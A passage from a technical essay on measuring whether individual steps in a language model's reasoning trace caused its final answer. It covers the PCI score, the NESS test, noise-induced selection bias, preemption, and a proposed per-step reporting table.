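*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) combines Halpern's approach with PNS. It starts with the example of a bank that normally checks credit scores only for men and rejects nearly everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, is turned down without a check. Changing only her gender wouldn't get her the loan, because the bank would then check her credit and reject her, and neither would changing only her credit, because the bank still wouldn't look at it. But if we hold fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check, changing her gender gets her the loan, so her gender was the cause.

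Their score, probabilistic causal impact (PCI), works like this:

1. Draw the random noise for one run.
2. Choose a random set of possible causes that includes the one being scored, and a random set of other variables to hold at their actual values.
3. Run the model twice with the same noise, once with the chosen causes at their actual values and once with alternatives.
4. Count a success if the outcome occurs in the first run but not in the second, and average over many draws.

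With a single yes-or-no cause and nothing else held fixed, this is PNS. In a version of the example where the bank checks 20% of women, Alice's credit has a higher PNS than her gender (0.18 versus 0.045) but a lower PCI (0.20 versus 0.26).

Halpern's definition requires only that a suitable context exist, while PCI averages over contexts and so can be estimated by sampling. In a benchmark with an hour of computing time, an exact search for causes failed at 17 variables, while PCI was still right 85% of the time with 89 variables. Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that many uninformative contexts can outweigh the one that reveals the cause, or the sample can miss that context.

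Another problem with using PCI on a trace is that it may change several steps at once and credit all of them. Suppose the car park trace had a fourth line that the model ignored, and the experimenter sampled evenly from all non-empty sets of lines. Line 3 would score 0.40, but the ignored line would score 0.27, because it would often be in a set with two lines that mattered. Testing one line at a time would give the ignored line a score of 0, but line 3 would also score 0. The ignored line's Shapley value is 0, because the Shapley value measures the change from that line alone in each context.

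Using the same noise in both runs also has the drawbacks described earlier for PNS with shared random numbers.

### What a pass doesn't establish

The NESS test is easy to pass. A closing line such as "So there are 64 wheels" passes because the model can copy the answer from it after the experimenter deletes everything else. A long trace has so many subsets of steps that most lines with any relevant content may pass in one of them. A pass shows that the model can use the step alongside some subset of the others, but not that it used the step in the original run.

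Noise makes the test even more permissive. Suppose a step has no effect, the model gives the reference answer half the time in every context, and the experimenter does 30 runs with the step and 30 without it in each context. The largest apparent effect will average about 0.13 across four contexts and about 0.39 across the 512 contexts of a ten-step trace. The same selection bias affects monitorability scores, and the remedy is again to split the runs.

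The test can also be too strict, because the experimenter usually leaves the question in place. If the model can work out the answer from the question without writing anything, it gives the reference answer in every context, and no step passes. This is like testing one of the merged fires while always keeping the other alight. The experimenter could include the question among the conditions to remove, and AttriCoT does delete sentences from the prompt. If the model then depends on a step, the step contains enough to replace the missing part of the question, but this doesn't show which of the two the model used when it had both.

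Preemption causes a similar problem. Suppose the model reaches 64 and then writes a check that arrives at 64 again. It may have used both calculations for its final answer, or it may have settled on 64 before it wrote the check. Edits to the text can give identical results in both cases. The check has no effect while the first calculation is intact and restores the answer when that calculation is missing. The courts can tell an early fire from a late one because they know when each reached the house, but a trace doesn't show when the model settled on its answer.

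A step's position can help show whether it affected the answer. *Reconsidering Overthinking* (2025) divides a trace at the first sentence containing the correct answer, to measure inefficient reasoning separately from a failure to stop. *APR* (2026) found a redundancy ratio of nearly 45% and describes the first complete answer as usually final. A step written after that point is therefore less likely to have changed the answer. But the answer may have been fixed well before the model wrote it down, or the model may still copy its final answer from the later step.

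Researchers could learn more from evidence inside the model. They could test whether the answer can already be read from the model's activations before it writes the check, and measure how much information the final answer draws from each calculation in the unedited run. Wei and colleagues tried a tool that might help. It blocks the model's attention (the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens) to a chosen piece of text while leaving the text in place. However, they were trying to reduce computation, and blocking one of two duplicates would still leave the other available. None of this evidence would be conclusive, since an answer that can be read from the activations isn't necessarily the one the model goes on to use.

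### A report for one step

A single score can't convey all of this, but a short table can. For line 3 of the car park trace, with deletion as the replacement and invented rates for a model that samples its answers, it might look like this:

| Context | S1 | S0 | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines 1 and 2 kept | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.60 to 1 |
| Line 1 kept, line 2 deleted | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.95 to 1 | 0.94 to 0.99 |
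| Lines 1 and 2 deleted | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.50 to 1 | 0.02 to 0.04 |

The top row shows that, in the trace as written, the answer hardly depended on line 3. The line passes the NESS test in the middle row's context, so the model can use it as a partial backup. The high PS in the top row applies only to the 5% of runs that fail without the line, and the wide range for PN in the bottom row applies only to the 4% of runs that succeed with it.

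Alongside the table, the report would need to give:

- the reference answer and the exact replacement
- whether the experimenter kept the later steps or let the model rewrite them
- the number of runs and the sampling error of each rate
- how many contexts the experimenter searched, and whether new runs confirmed the one that passed
- any assumption used to narrow the ranges, such as monotonicity or shared random numbers

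This approach combines the bounds from Tian and Pearl, the NESS test from Wright and Beckers, and the editing and sampling methods from studies of reasoning traces, but the combination has not been tested.
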